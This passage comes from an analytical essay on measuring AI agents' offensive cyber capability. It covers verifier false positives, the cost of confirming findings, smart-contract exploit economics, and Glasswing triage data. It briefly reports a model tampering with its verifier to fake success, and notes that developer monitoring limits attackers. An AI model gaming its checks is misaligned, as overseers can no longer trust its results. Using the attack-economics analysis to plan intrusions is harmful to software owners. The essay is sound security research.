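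A working exploit proves more, but only for the configuration the tester used. Wang and colleagues ran the main ExploitGym tests with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with them on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. OpenAI's experts ran into the same problem in their browser test. GPT-6 Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. Adapting the exploit to that release took another 12 hours.

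An exploit may also work only some of the time. An attacker with a private copy of the target can easily measure how often by running the exploit repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues note that stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because a buyer may get only one chance to use them. ExploitBench requires three successful rounds, which screens out the most erratic exploits but does not test whether an exploit would work on an unknown software version. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their scores as success rates for real attacks.

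### Which of these errors matter to an attacker

An attacker who wants a company's files does not care which bug gives access to them. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for 120 of them. Mythos Preview captured 226 and used the intended flaw for 157. Wang and colleagues report the lower numbers as successes in order to compare models on the same flaws and help defenders judge how serious a particular flaw is. The higher numbers are the relevant ones for an attacker who faces exactly those programs.

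But many of those programs are old versions, which tend to contain other flaws that are already public. OpenAI describes an ExploitBench task in which GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had received, recalled a different V8 flaw from the following year, and exploited that one instead. This shortcut would work against anyone still running the old version, but not against a target with current patches. The higher counts therefore probably overstate an attacker's chances against well-maintained software.

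Some unintended successes are more worrying because they involve previously unknown flaws. On CyberGym, agents trying to reproduce known flaws accidentally found about ten new ones. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on V8 vulnerabilities from the summer of 2026, the model used two unknown flaws as parts of its exploits. A grader that accepts only the intended flaw would count such an attempt as a failure, although it may be the most valuable result an attacker could get.

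The errors that hurt an attacker are false acceptances, where a failed attempt is counted as a success. An attacker who treats every crash as a success will waste time and money on bugs that can't be exploited. One who tests against a copy with weaker defences will have an exploit that fails on the real target. An agent that tampers with the verifier, as GPT-5.2 tried to do in Heelan's experiment, also produces a false acceptance, which the attacker may not discover until they use the exploit.

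Verified best-of-k comes close to pass@k when the check tests for the exact outcome the attacker wants on a faithful copy of the target, because false acceptances are then rare. Heelan's shell scenarios are a good example. With a crash detector, the two metrics are just as close if the goal is to produce a crash. If the goal is to run code on someone's machine, the same detector may accept mostly results that don't work, and pass@k for crashes is a poor measure of the attacker's chances.

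### Flaws with no cheap verifier

All of these checks depend on a visible sign that something has gone wrong, and errors in business logic often give none. Suppose an online shop pays a refund twice when a customer cancels an order at the right moment. The program doesn't crash or touch forbidden memory. Whether the second payment is a flaw depends on what the shop's owner intended, which a general-purpose tool can't observe. Many errors in access rules are similar. A clinic's website may show receptionists records that only doctors should see, and the rule against it may appear only in a policy document or not be written down. When an agent reports such a flaw, someone who knows the organisation has to judge whether it is one.

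Some of these flaws become easy to check once somebody has turned the rule into a test. If one customer should never see another's invoices, a tester can put a secret string in one account and see whether the agent can retrieve it from the other. The tester has to write new rules for each application, but can reuse them for any number of attempts. Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, are an exception, because an attacker can run the theft in a simulation and count the profit.

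An attacker usually can't do that with the shop. Its software runs on the company's servers, so there may be no copy to practise on, and the only way to find out whether the shop pays twice is to ask for a refund. Heelan expects tasks like this, where part of the search must happen on the real target, to be harder to automate than writing exploits.

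## When do false positives make pass@k misleading?

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025) describes an experiment with no automatic verifier. He gave OpenAI's o3 model part of ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, and asked it to look for places where the code uses memory after releasing it. The model had no tools and couldn't run anything, so Heelan had to check each report himself. Pass@k doesn't measure that work, because its score depends only on the true reports, however many false ones there are.

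### Heelan's o3 experiment

Heelan had already found one such flaw by hand and used it as a benchmark. He first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, roughly the minimum needed to understand the flaw, and ran it 100 times. He told the model to report nothing rather than risk a false positive, though he doesn't know whether this helped. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66, and Heelan counts 28 reports as false positives. He doesn't explain why these figures add up to 102, but a run that produced more than one report could account for it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never did.

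o3 succeeded in 8 of 100 attempts, which gives a pass@50 of 99.7%. By that metric it had nearly solved the task, but only 8 of its 36 reports (22%) were real.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in 1 of 100 runs. While reading the other reports, he came across a similar flaw he hadn't known about. He doesn't say how many runs reported it, though Willison, a software developer who wrote about the experiment, understood that only one did. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

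A benchmark that looked only for the known flaw would have counted the new one as a failure, and a tired reader might have made the same mistake. Some of o3's reports on the shorter code also avoided an error in Heelan's fix for the known flaw, but he admits that with so many false positives he might not have read them carefully enough to notice.

### How newer models do

The closest later test used the same flaw. In *slice*, a developer known as noperator ran a conventional code-analysis query over 26,400 lines of ksmbd and got 1,722 possible flaws. Keeping only those that involved short chains of function calls reduced the list to 217. GPT-5 mini then cut it to about nine, and GPT-5 examined those in more depth. GPT-5 reported the known flaw in all ten runs, at an average of $3.35 each. In one run it also reported another flaw, which noperator had not yet reviewed. That detection rate is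 far better than 8 in 100, but noperator knew about the flaw in advance and wrote a query broad enough to catch it.

Tests that use only flawed code can make a model look much better than it is. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, whose company AISLE builds a system for finding flaws, gave six models a function from the operating system FreeBSD that contained a serious flaw. Each model found the flaw in all three of its runs, a pass@1 of 100%. Fort then gave them the repaired function, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both versions. Three others reported a vulnerability in every run on both, so their answers did not distinguish the flawed code from the repaired code. Fort acknowledges that the prompt may have encouraged the models to find something.

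Supplying more code makes the problem worse, as it did for o3. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-analysis tools, tested five models on two known flaws, with eight runs per model and flaw. When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs. In 71 runs they led with a different function, and the other 6 produced no answer. Some of those 71 findings could also be real flaws. When given only the flawed FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each recognised the nature of the flaw in all eight runs, but that result is hard to judge without a repaired version for comparison.

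Some newer models make far fewer false reports. In Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* (August 2026), roughly 70% to 90% of most models' reports on a benchmark of web flaws were correct. Several of those models found only 13% to 17% of the flaws. Pass@k makes such a model look weak, although someone who acts on its reports will usually find a real flaw.

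The share of reports that are real also depends on how many flaws the code contains. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the curl security team spent several hours on them and agreed with only one, and three of the others were false positives. Five reports are too few to estimate the share that are real, but a low share would not be surprising, because the curl project had already published 188 vulnerabilities. When fewer flaws remain in a program, a larger share of reports will be false, even if the model is no more error-prone.

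### What a confirmed finding costs

Suppose an attempt costs a and produces, on average, p real reports and f false ones, and that checking a report costs t. (Here f and t describe the reports and the cost of checking them. In the earlier formula for verified best-of-k, the same letters stood for the verifier's acceptance rates.) An attacker who checks every report spends an average of a + (p + f)t per attempt and gets p confirmed findings. The expected cost per confirmed finding is therefore

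(a + (p + f)t) / p

This assumes the check never errs. The formula equals a/p + t(1 + f/p), where the first term is the expected cost per success from before and the second is the cost of checking.

For Heelan's shorter test, p is 0.08 and f is 0.28. If an attempt costs $1, the cost of a confirmed finding rises from about $13 when a check costs 10 cents to about $460 when a check costs $100, while pass@k stays the same. A fast automatic test might cost 10 cents, and $100 would buy perhaps an hour of an expert's time.

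The longer test produced about 50 false reports for each real one. If one run in a hundred produces a real report, then p = 0.01 and f = 0.5. The table keeps the cost at $1 per attempt for both tests, although o3 read almost four times as much text in the longer one. For noperator's runs, the table uses the actual cost of $3.35 and counts the unreviewed report as false.

| | Reports to check per real finding | Cost per confirmed finding, at 10 cents a check | Cost per confirmed finding, at $100 a check |
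|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 3,300 lines | 4.5 | $13 | $463 |
| o3, 12,000 lines | 51 | $105 | $5,200 |
| noperator's GPT-5 runs | 1.1 | $3.46 | $113 |

In the first row, checking costs more than the attempts once t exceeds a/(p + f), or about $2.78. Beyond that point, cheaper models don't help much. If o3 were free, the $463 would fall only to $450. Most of the savings have to come from fewer false reports or cheaper checks.

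Human review may be getting slower. A well-written report used to suggest careful work, and triage staff could quickly reject a sloppy one. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that language models have removed this shortcut, and that the hard part is now deciding whether a well-structured report describes a real flaw.

### A ceiling that more attempts cannot raise

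The formula above assumes a perfect verifier, but an attacker may have to rely on one that makes mistakes. In the noisier case, with p = 0.01 and f = 0.5, a verifier that accepts 90% of real reports and 5% of false ones would accept an average of 0.009 real reports and 0.025 false ones per attempt. Only about 26% of the accepted reports would be real.

If an attempt produces at most one report, and the attacker acts on the first one that the verifier accepts, the chances of success are as follows:

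| Attempts | pass@k | Verified best-of-k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 30 | 26% | 17% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 500 | 99% | 26% |

With ten attempts, pass@k and verified best-of-k are close, because the verifier has had few chances to accept a false report. By 100 attempts it has almost certainly accepted something, and more attempts can't change the share of accepted reports that are real, so verified success levels off. This follows from Iyengar's formula for verified best-of-k. Iyengar also proves that while the expected number of false acceptances is small, verified success stays close to pass@k, apart from the real results that the verifier misses.

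The ceiling applies to an attacker who can act on only one report. In the example, 500 attempts yield about 17 accepted reports, with an almost 99% chance that at least one is real. An attacker who can try all 17 on the target will very probably succeed, in about four tries on average. The target then serves as a second verifier, which works as long as failed tries have no consequences.

An attacker with many attempts can also tolerate a stricter verifier. If the verifier accepts half of all real reports and 0.1% of false ones, the attacker's chance of success is 5% after ten attempts, less than the 8% in the table, but 85% after 500. Iyengar found the same pattern in real data from programming agents. With one attempt per task, using a model to filter the agent's work lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected good solutions and there were no others to replace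 them. The best policy was to use no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one from four attempts on.

The verifier's ROC curve describes this trade-off between missing real results and accepting false ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the gap between a sampling method's result and the best possible one depends on that curve and on how well the model's attempts cover the good solutions.

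### Why a late success deserves less trust

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the best-known argument for such a ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues pointed out that retrying until an answer passes a test doesn't make a passing answer any more likely to be correct. Many researchers at the time hoped that a weak model could match a strong one this way. But if 80% of the weak model's passing answers are correct, and the strong model is right 85% of the time on its first attempt, the weak model can never match that accuracy, even with unlimited free attempts.

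Stroebl and colleagues checked this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each task has a small set of original tests, which they used as the verifier, and a much larger set, which they treated as the true measure of correctness. They collected at least 200 answers per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. Answers that passed the original tests failed the larger set more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, however many attempts they made. Much of the effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling disappears with a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker.

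Stroebl and colleagues also show that passing answers become less trustworthy as the number of attempts grows. This didn't happen in the o3 example because every attempt had the same chance of success, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Their simple model of this uses values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct answer, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. An answer that passes on the first attempt is wrong about 16% of the time. If the first four answers fail and the fifth passes, the task is almost certainly a hard one, and the answer is wrong about 63% of the time.

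*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic verifier and found that these were wrong more often on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated the number of errors.

The effect may be even stronger in a search for unknown flaws, because some code has none. Suppose half of the programs an attacker examines contain a flaw that the agent can find. On those programs, the agent performs as o3 did in Heelan's shorter test. On the others, it makes false reports at the same rate but never a real one. The verifier again accepts 90% of real reports and 5% of false ones. If the verifier accepts a report on the first attempt, that report has a 72% chance of being real. If it accepts nothing for 50 attempts and then accepts a report, the chance is about 10%, because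 the program probably has no flaw that the agent can find.

An attacker who loses something by acting on a false result should therefore sometimes stop early, even if further attempts would use no resources. With the values for Llama 3.1 8B, if the loss from a wrong answer equals the gain from a correct one, two attempts are worth making but a third isn't. If the loss is ten times the gain, even the first attempt isn't worth making. Stroebl and colleagues also ran the calculation on real answers from four models. When the loss was four times the gain, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each model. These are small programming tasks with fixed tests, so the exact numbers don't apply to attacks. The answers also became less reliable much faster for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

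Later work by Iyengar can be consistent with the earlier finding that weaker models produce more false positives, because it measures a different rate. Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that pass. Only 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed HumanEval's original tests, compared with 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. The ceiling depends on the share of passing answers that are wrong. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, that share would be about 3% for GPT-4o and 12% for Vicuna. Because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, even though it makes fewer of them, an attacker who switches to a better model can't assume that the old verifier is as accurate as before.

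### When the evaluator's own check is wrong

Even a correct pass@k can overstate what an attacker could do with the results. If the evaluator's grader accepts failed attempts, pass@k itself is wrong, and the error grows with k. Suppose an agent never succeeds, but the grader wrongly accepts 1% of its attempts. Its measured pass@1 is only 1%, but its measured pass@12 is 11% and its measured pass@100 is 63%.

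Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found this kind of inflation in mathematics. The usual automatic check covers only the final answer, so they had people also read the reasoning and reject correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. This lowered pass@k much more than it lowered the score for a single answer chosen by another model. The comparison with hacking is loose, because an exploit can work even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. But a grader that accepts any crash or any plausible report can also produce false positives, and pass@k gives it k chances to do so on every task.

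### Can better checking make the noise harmless?

In the comments under his post, Heelan replied to a reader who doubted that language models could be trusted to analyse code. He wrote that it doesn't matter if a model produces "99% nonsense" as long as the user has some way to verify the results, because the user can then filter it out.

This is correct if the verifier is accurate enough. If 99 of every 100 reports are false and a verifier accepts 90% of the real ones, it must accept no more than about 0.1% of the false ones for nine out of ten accepted reports to be real. If it accepts 1% of the false ones, an accepted report is slightly more likely to be false than real. The automatic checks for crashes and captured flags can plausibly meet the 0.1% standard when they test for the outcome the attacker wants. *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes* gives an example from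 ksmbd, the same part of the kernel that Heelan studied. A modified version of Qwen 3.5 27B, a fairly small open model, went over the code repeatedly for a couple of days with a verifier and found new flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster with the same setup.

A person or model that only reads a report is unlikely to be that accurate, but checking each report several times can help. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of real reports and 5% of false ones. If it checks every report twice and its errors are independent, the share of accepted reports that are real rises from 26% to 87%. A third check raises it to 99%.

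The checks' errors may not be independent, because a false report that passes one check may be convincing enough to pass the next. Suppose 60% of the false reports that pass the first check would pass any number of further checks, and the second check catches the rest. Two checks then raise the share of real reports to only 35%. A third lowers it to 33%, because it rejects some real reports and none of the remaining false ones.

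Iyengar measured how much language models share their errors when they judge answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight models. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine was nearly useless there, because it raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. A vote raises the ceiling on the success rate only if it improves the ratio of correct to wrong answers accepted, and an attacker would have to test that for each kind of task.

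The clearest security example comes from *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), which used teams of agents to look for flaws in widely used software. More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, an encryption library, and all ten assigned to review one reported flaw confirmed it. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw didn't exist. All the reviewers had made the same wrong assumption about how the code behaved. Kim and colleagues, whom Agarwal cites, found that two language models agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong, and that more capable models share more of their errors.

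Agarwal responded by telling some agents to disprove each report without seeing the original argument, adding a reviewer from a different company's model family, and requiring a practical test before disclosure. Over 31 days, this process rejected about 79% of some 171 candidates, and the rest led to four officially recorded vulnerabilities. It isn't clear which safeguards mattered, because Agarwal changed the process along the way and never tested them separately. The number of real flaws the process rejected is also unknown. In at least one case, the agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw, in an image-colour library, and it was kept only because another agent, with different instructions, found a realistic way to trigger it.

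Telling an agent to disprove reports may not be enough. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, summarises another team's experience with an agent whose raw findings were about 80% false. A second agent, told to disprove those findings, reduced the figure to about 60%, which means it rejected at least five-eighths of the false ones. The two models in noperator's test did much better, cutting 217 candidates to one or two, but they were looking for a single type of flaw and received the relevant code with each candidate.

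Even a practical test can contain the same errors as the report it is supposed to check. One of Agarwal's agents wrote a proof of concept for another encryption library, wolfSSL, that appeared to detect a leak of secret data. The library had leaked nothing, and the program had detected a value it had calculated itself.

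## Do attackers pay the same filtering bill as defenders?

A false report takes an attacker about as long to check as it takes a defender, but an attacker who needs only one way into a program can usually stop at the first report that works. The program's maintainers have to check every report, since any of them might describe a flaw that somebody will use, and then fix the real flaws.

### Two stopping rules

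Suppose a search of one program produces R real reports and F false ones, and nobody can tell them apart without checking. If R is at least 1, an attacker who checks them in random order needs 1 + F/(R + 1) checks on average to reach a real one. A defender needs F + R checks and R fixes. With 80 false reports, the two compare like this:

| Real reports | Attacker's expected checks | Defender's checks | Defender's fixes |
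|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80, finding nothing | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 41 | 81 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 100 | 20 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 120 | 40 |

Extra flaws add to the defender's work but shorten the attacker's search, because the attacker can stop early. If there are no flaws, both sides check all 80 reports.

Attackers and defenders need almost the same number of checks per real finding. If 20 of 100 reports are real, an attacker makes 4.8 checks on average to find one, and a defender makes 100 checks to find all 20, or five each. The earlier formula for the cost per confirmed finding therefore applies to both, but an attacker may need only one finding, while a defender has to confirm every real flaw and then pay to fix it.

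An attacker thus needs to know the expected cost of the first useful success. Flaws that the search misses hardly matter, as long as it finds one that works. A defender needs to know the precision of the reports (the share that are real), which determines how much checking each fix requires, and the search's coverage (the share of the program's flaws that it finds). If a program has 20 flaws and the defender has an independent 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, there is still a 64% chance that at least one remains. The calculation is the same as for pass^k, where every attempt has to succeed.

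### When profit is the verifier

Smart contracts give an attacker an unusually clear signal of when to stop trying. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes an agent called A1 that writes an exploit and runs it on a private copy of the blockchain. The exploit has worked if it ends with more money than it started with. Otherwise, A1 gets the results and tries again, up to five times per run.

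Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 contracts that had suffered real attacks, using six language models and two runs per model and contract. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, succeeding in 39 of 72 runs at an average cost of $3.59 per run, or less than $7 per success. Together, the models succeeded on 26 of the contracts. Five of those counted as successes even though the exploits earned almost nothing, because the check accepted any gain.

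All 36 contracts had a known flaw, but most contracts don't, so Gervais and Zhou also modelled a race in which an attacker and a defender scan new contracts with the same tool. Each scan costs c = $3, a share ρ = 0.1% of contracts can be exploited, and each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. If a flawed contract holds V dollars, the attacker's expected profit per scan is ρV/2 − c, which is positive when V exceeds $6,000. The defender earns a bounty of 10% of V, so the defender expects a profit only when V exceeds $60,000.

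The tenfold gap comes entirely from the bounty, since both sides pay the same for scanning. Gervais and Zhou say that their model leaves out the cost of human triage, so it can't show which side pays more for filtering. The thresholds are rough because the $3 figure, which is supposed to be near the top of o3-pro's cost range, is below its average of $3.59, and because the formula ignores the flaws that a scan misses. Correcting these problems would raise both thresholds but leave the ratio at ten to one.

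The "defender" here is a bounty hunter, not the contract's owner, who stands to lose all of V. On the same assumptions, an owner who scans before launch has no rival to race and breaks even at $3,000, if a thief would otherwise have taken the money. An owner can therefore have more reason to scan than an attacker does.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, measured costs on contracts not known to be flawed. They first built a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, each scored on its best of eight runs, together exploited 207 of them. An exploit counted only if it made a profit of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's currency, which excluded trivial gains. Because the check measures profit, which is what a thief wants, verified best-of-8 should be very close to pass@8 here. But Xiao and colleagues point out that the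 benchmark can't show whether such attacks would pay, since they had selected contracts already known to be vulnerable.

On October 3, 2025, researchers ran agents in simulation on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 a run. It found two exploitable contracts worth $3,694 together, for a profit of $218. Most of the money went to runs that found nothing.

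The two successes amount to 0.07% of the contracts, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou assumed, although the agent may have missed some flaws. The measured cost per success is $1,738, but with only two successes, a standard 95% interval runs from about $480 to $14,000.

The profit also depends on exploiting the flaw before anyone else does. A well-meaning hacker rescued the money from one of the contracts while Xiao and colleagues were trying to arrange a rescue. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the other contract, a thief drained it. If an attacker is first only half the time, the expected revenue falls to $1,847 and the scan loses money. But costs have been falling. Over four generations of Anthropic's models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds.

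### Attackers have false positives too

The scan made money only because checking was almost free. If the attacker had paid someone 10 cents to check the result of each run, the extra $285 would have turned the $218 profit into a loss.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, made this argument about email fraud. Sending the first message to millions of people costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long conversation that takes work. People who reply and later back out are the scammer's false positives. According to Herley, the emails tell absurd stories because these put off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes fewer conversations.

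Herley calls a target viable if attacking it would be profitable. For an attacker who goes after everyone, the earlier break-even rule applies, with the share of viable targets as the success rate. If 1% of targets are viable, the net gain from a successful attack must be more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Xiao and colleagues' scan narrowly met this rule. At $1.22 a run and an average revenue of $1,847, at least 0.066% of the contracts had to yield an exploit, and 0.070% did.

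An attacker who can't profitably attack everyone has to select targets, which works badly when viable ones are rare. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the attacker ranks targets fairly well. When one target in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the viable ones. When one in a hundred is viable, it reaches only 34%, because attacking the rest would waste too many attempts. A tenfold drop in the share of viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. Learning to rank targets better requires many examples of past victims, which are hard to collect when victims are rare.

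Smart contracts are easier to rank as targets than people are. Xiao and colleagues used public data to cut a list of 9.4 million contracts to 2,849, for example by dropping any token with less than $1,000 available for trading. An attacker can skip unpromising contracts this way, but an owner can't skip their own contract.

Herley's one exception to the rule is an attack that costs nothing, which is profitable however rare its victims are. Cheaper models bring attackers closer to zero cost, but only for the work a model does. Herley observes that "few programs output cash." A thief with stolen bank passwords, for example, still needs accomplices to move the money. Smart contracts are unusual because the exploit itself delivers the money. In most other attacks, each false acceptance may waste hours of human work on the attacker's side.

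### Better reports, more work

A defender with a good filter can still have many real flaws to fix. Willison (2026) quotes Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, on how AI-generated bug reports changed within a few months. At first they were mostly a nuisance, because anyone could quickly produce a plausible report and Mozilla's staff needed much longer to answer it. Then the models improved, and Mozilla got better at combining them to filter out false reports. Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws found in a first trial of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, up from about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Filtering reduced the work wasted on false reports, but an attacker with the same list could have stopped after one useful flaw.

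The curl project went through a similar change with far fewer people. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began banning anyone who submitted what the team judged to be AI slop, and compared the volume of reports to an attack on the project. A year later, Stenberg wrote that the reports were much better but were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024, more than one a day. The pressure on the team was greater than ever. A developer on the Linux kernel's security list described the same trend. The list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and more maintainers had been brought in to handle them. Higher precision reduces the work per real finding, but the total work still rises if the number of findings grows faster than the work per finding falls.

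Precision can fall again when a finder leaves the checking to the maintainers. In October 2026 Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can request, and the projects judge the findings themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl had published 34 of the resulting reports by early November. The curl team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine for later.

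An attacker can check fewer reports than the defender only if the list contains a vulnerability the attacker can use. An attacker who checked the 25 judged reports in random order would have reached a real vulnerability after 3.7 checks on average, but all six real ones were low severity. An attacker who needed a serious flaw would probably have checked all 25, as many as the defender, and found nothing.

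### Why so few findings are fixed

The largest public record of AI findings comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, compared the 37,966 findings Anthropic reported on November 2 with the 217 marked as fixed in its public ledger, and wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure".

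The comparison doesn't show how many findings were false. Anthropic (2026) gives totals for each stage of the process on the same date. If the findings that it sent straight to maintainers had not also gone through outside review, the totals imply this breakdown:

| Status on November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Neither reviewed nor reported | 28,365 |
| Reviewed and rejected | 367 |
| Confirmed but not reported | 4,147 |
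| Reported but not patched | 4,458 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most of the unfixed findings were waiting for triage, and others were waiting for Anthropic to report them or for maintainers to release a patch. Patched findings make up 1.7% of all findings and 12% of those that maintainers had received, but neither figure measures precision.

The two sources also give different numbers of fixes, 217 in the ledger and 629 on the dashboard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger properly. The ledger omits most details of a flaw until the flaw's disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, concludes that some of VulnCheck's criticism is valid and some rests on a misreading. Cornelißen adds that the public numbers leave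 out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. That is far above the 24% at curl (six of the 25 judged reports), but the two numbers measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms focused on findings that looked serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The scanner's reports had not gone through the firms.

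Some findings counted as correct in the 94.2% are worth more to an attacker than to a defender. A duplicate report wastes a maintainer's time, but an attacker who found the flaw first could use it just as well. An exaggerated severity rating can mislead both sides. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. An attacker who chose leads by Claude's ratings would waste effort on many flaws that the maintainers rated lower.

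After triage, a defender still has to write a patch, which is harder to get right than an exploit in one respect, because it has to close every route to the flaw without breaking anything else, while an exploit needs only one working route. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws. Few of the patches met this standard, and many closed only some of the routes or passed the tests without removing the cause.

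Smart contracts show a similar gap. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 43.7% for exploiting flaws and 23.4% for patching them. The two tasks have different graders, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models can currently do more of the attacker's work than the defender's.

### What exploitation rates can show

By November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks that used two of them, or 0.45%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) describes a broader count for the first half of the year, in which attackers had used 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Two cases are too few to show that the rate for flaws credited to Anthropic is different, since its 95% confidence interval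 runs from about 0.05% to 1.6%.

These rates show that the number of AI findings is a poor predictor of the number of attacks, but they don't show that filtering takes attackers a lot of effort. Most flaws would go unused even if filtering took no effort, because an attacker with one good way into a system has no use for hundreds of others. The same would happen if filtering took so much effort that attackers gave up.

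The counts also cover mainly flaws that defenders found and published, often with a patch already available. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret, and it enters the count only if someone detects the attack and learns how the attacker found it. About 23% of the exploited vulnerabilities that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, but that figure does not show how many of them attackers had found with AI. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation was 80 days, so it is too early to judge many of the flaws published in the autumn.

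Measuring how much effort attackers spend on filtering would require a record of the leads they checked and abandoned. Defenders leave such a record in their ledgers and bug trackers, but attackers have no reason to publish one.

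## What if the attacker cannot retry freely?

An attacker with a private copy of the target can fail hundreds of times without the owner knowing. Heelan separates this offline work from tasks that require some searching on the live target, such as getting into a network, moving between machines, keeping access and taking data out. An attacker can't do all of this searching in advance, because it depends partly on what the network contains. One wrong action can expose the agent, get it removed from the network and ruin the operation.

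Heelan says his QuickJS experiment, in which agents wrote exploits offline, gives less information about tasks on live systems. He still thinks it would be odd if AI could never do them, because engineers who keep companies' servers running also have to search for solutions on a live system where some mistakes, such as deleting the main database, can't be undone. In January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated these engineers' work. If companies start selling agents that do it with general-purpose models, he expects the same models to be able to automate more of an intrusion.

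Offline search can also be visible to the model's developer. An attacker who uses a model hosted by its developer sends every attempt through the developer's servers, and OpenAI, for example, has a monitoring and enforcement system to disrupt misuse. If the developer closes the account after 50 attempts, k is 50, even if the attacker has money for more. Running an open-weight model on private hardware avoids this.

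### When any failure may be the last

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. After an unnoticed failure, the attacker is back where they started. The probability P of eventually succeeding therefore satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which gives

P = p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 0.05 and d = 0.1, the attacker's overall chance of success, P, is 34%. Pass@100 is 99.4%, but an attacker who plans 100 attempts will make fewer than seven on average before succeeding or being shut out. Planning ten attempts already gives a 27% chance, and planning more cannot raise it above 34%. With p = 0.5 and the same d, P is 91%.

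| Success rate per attempt | No failures noticed | 1% noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
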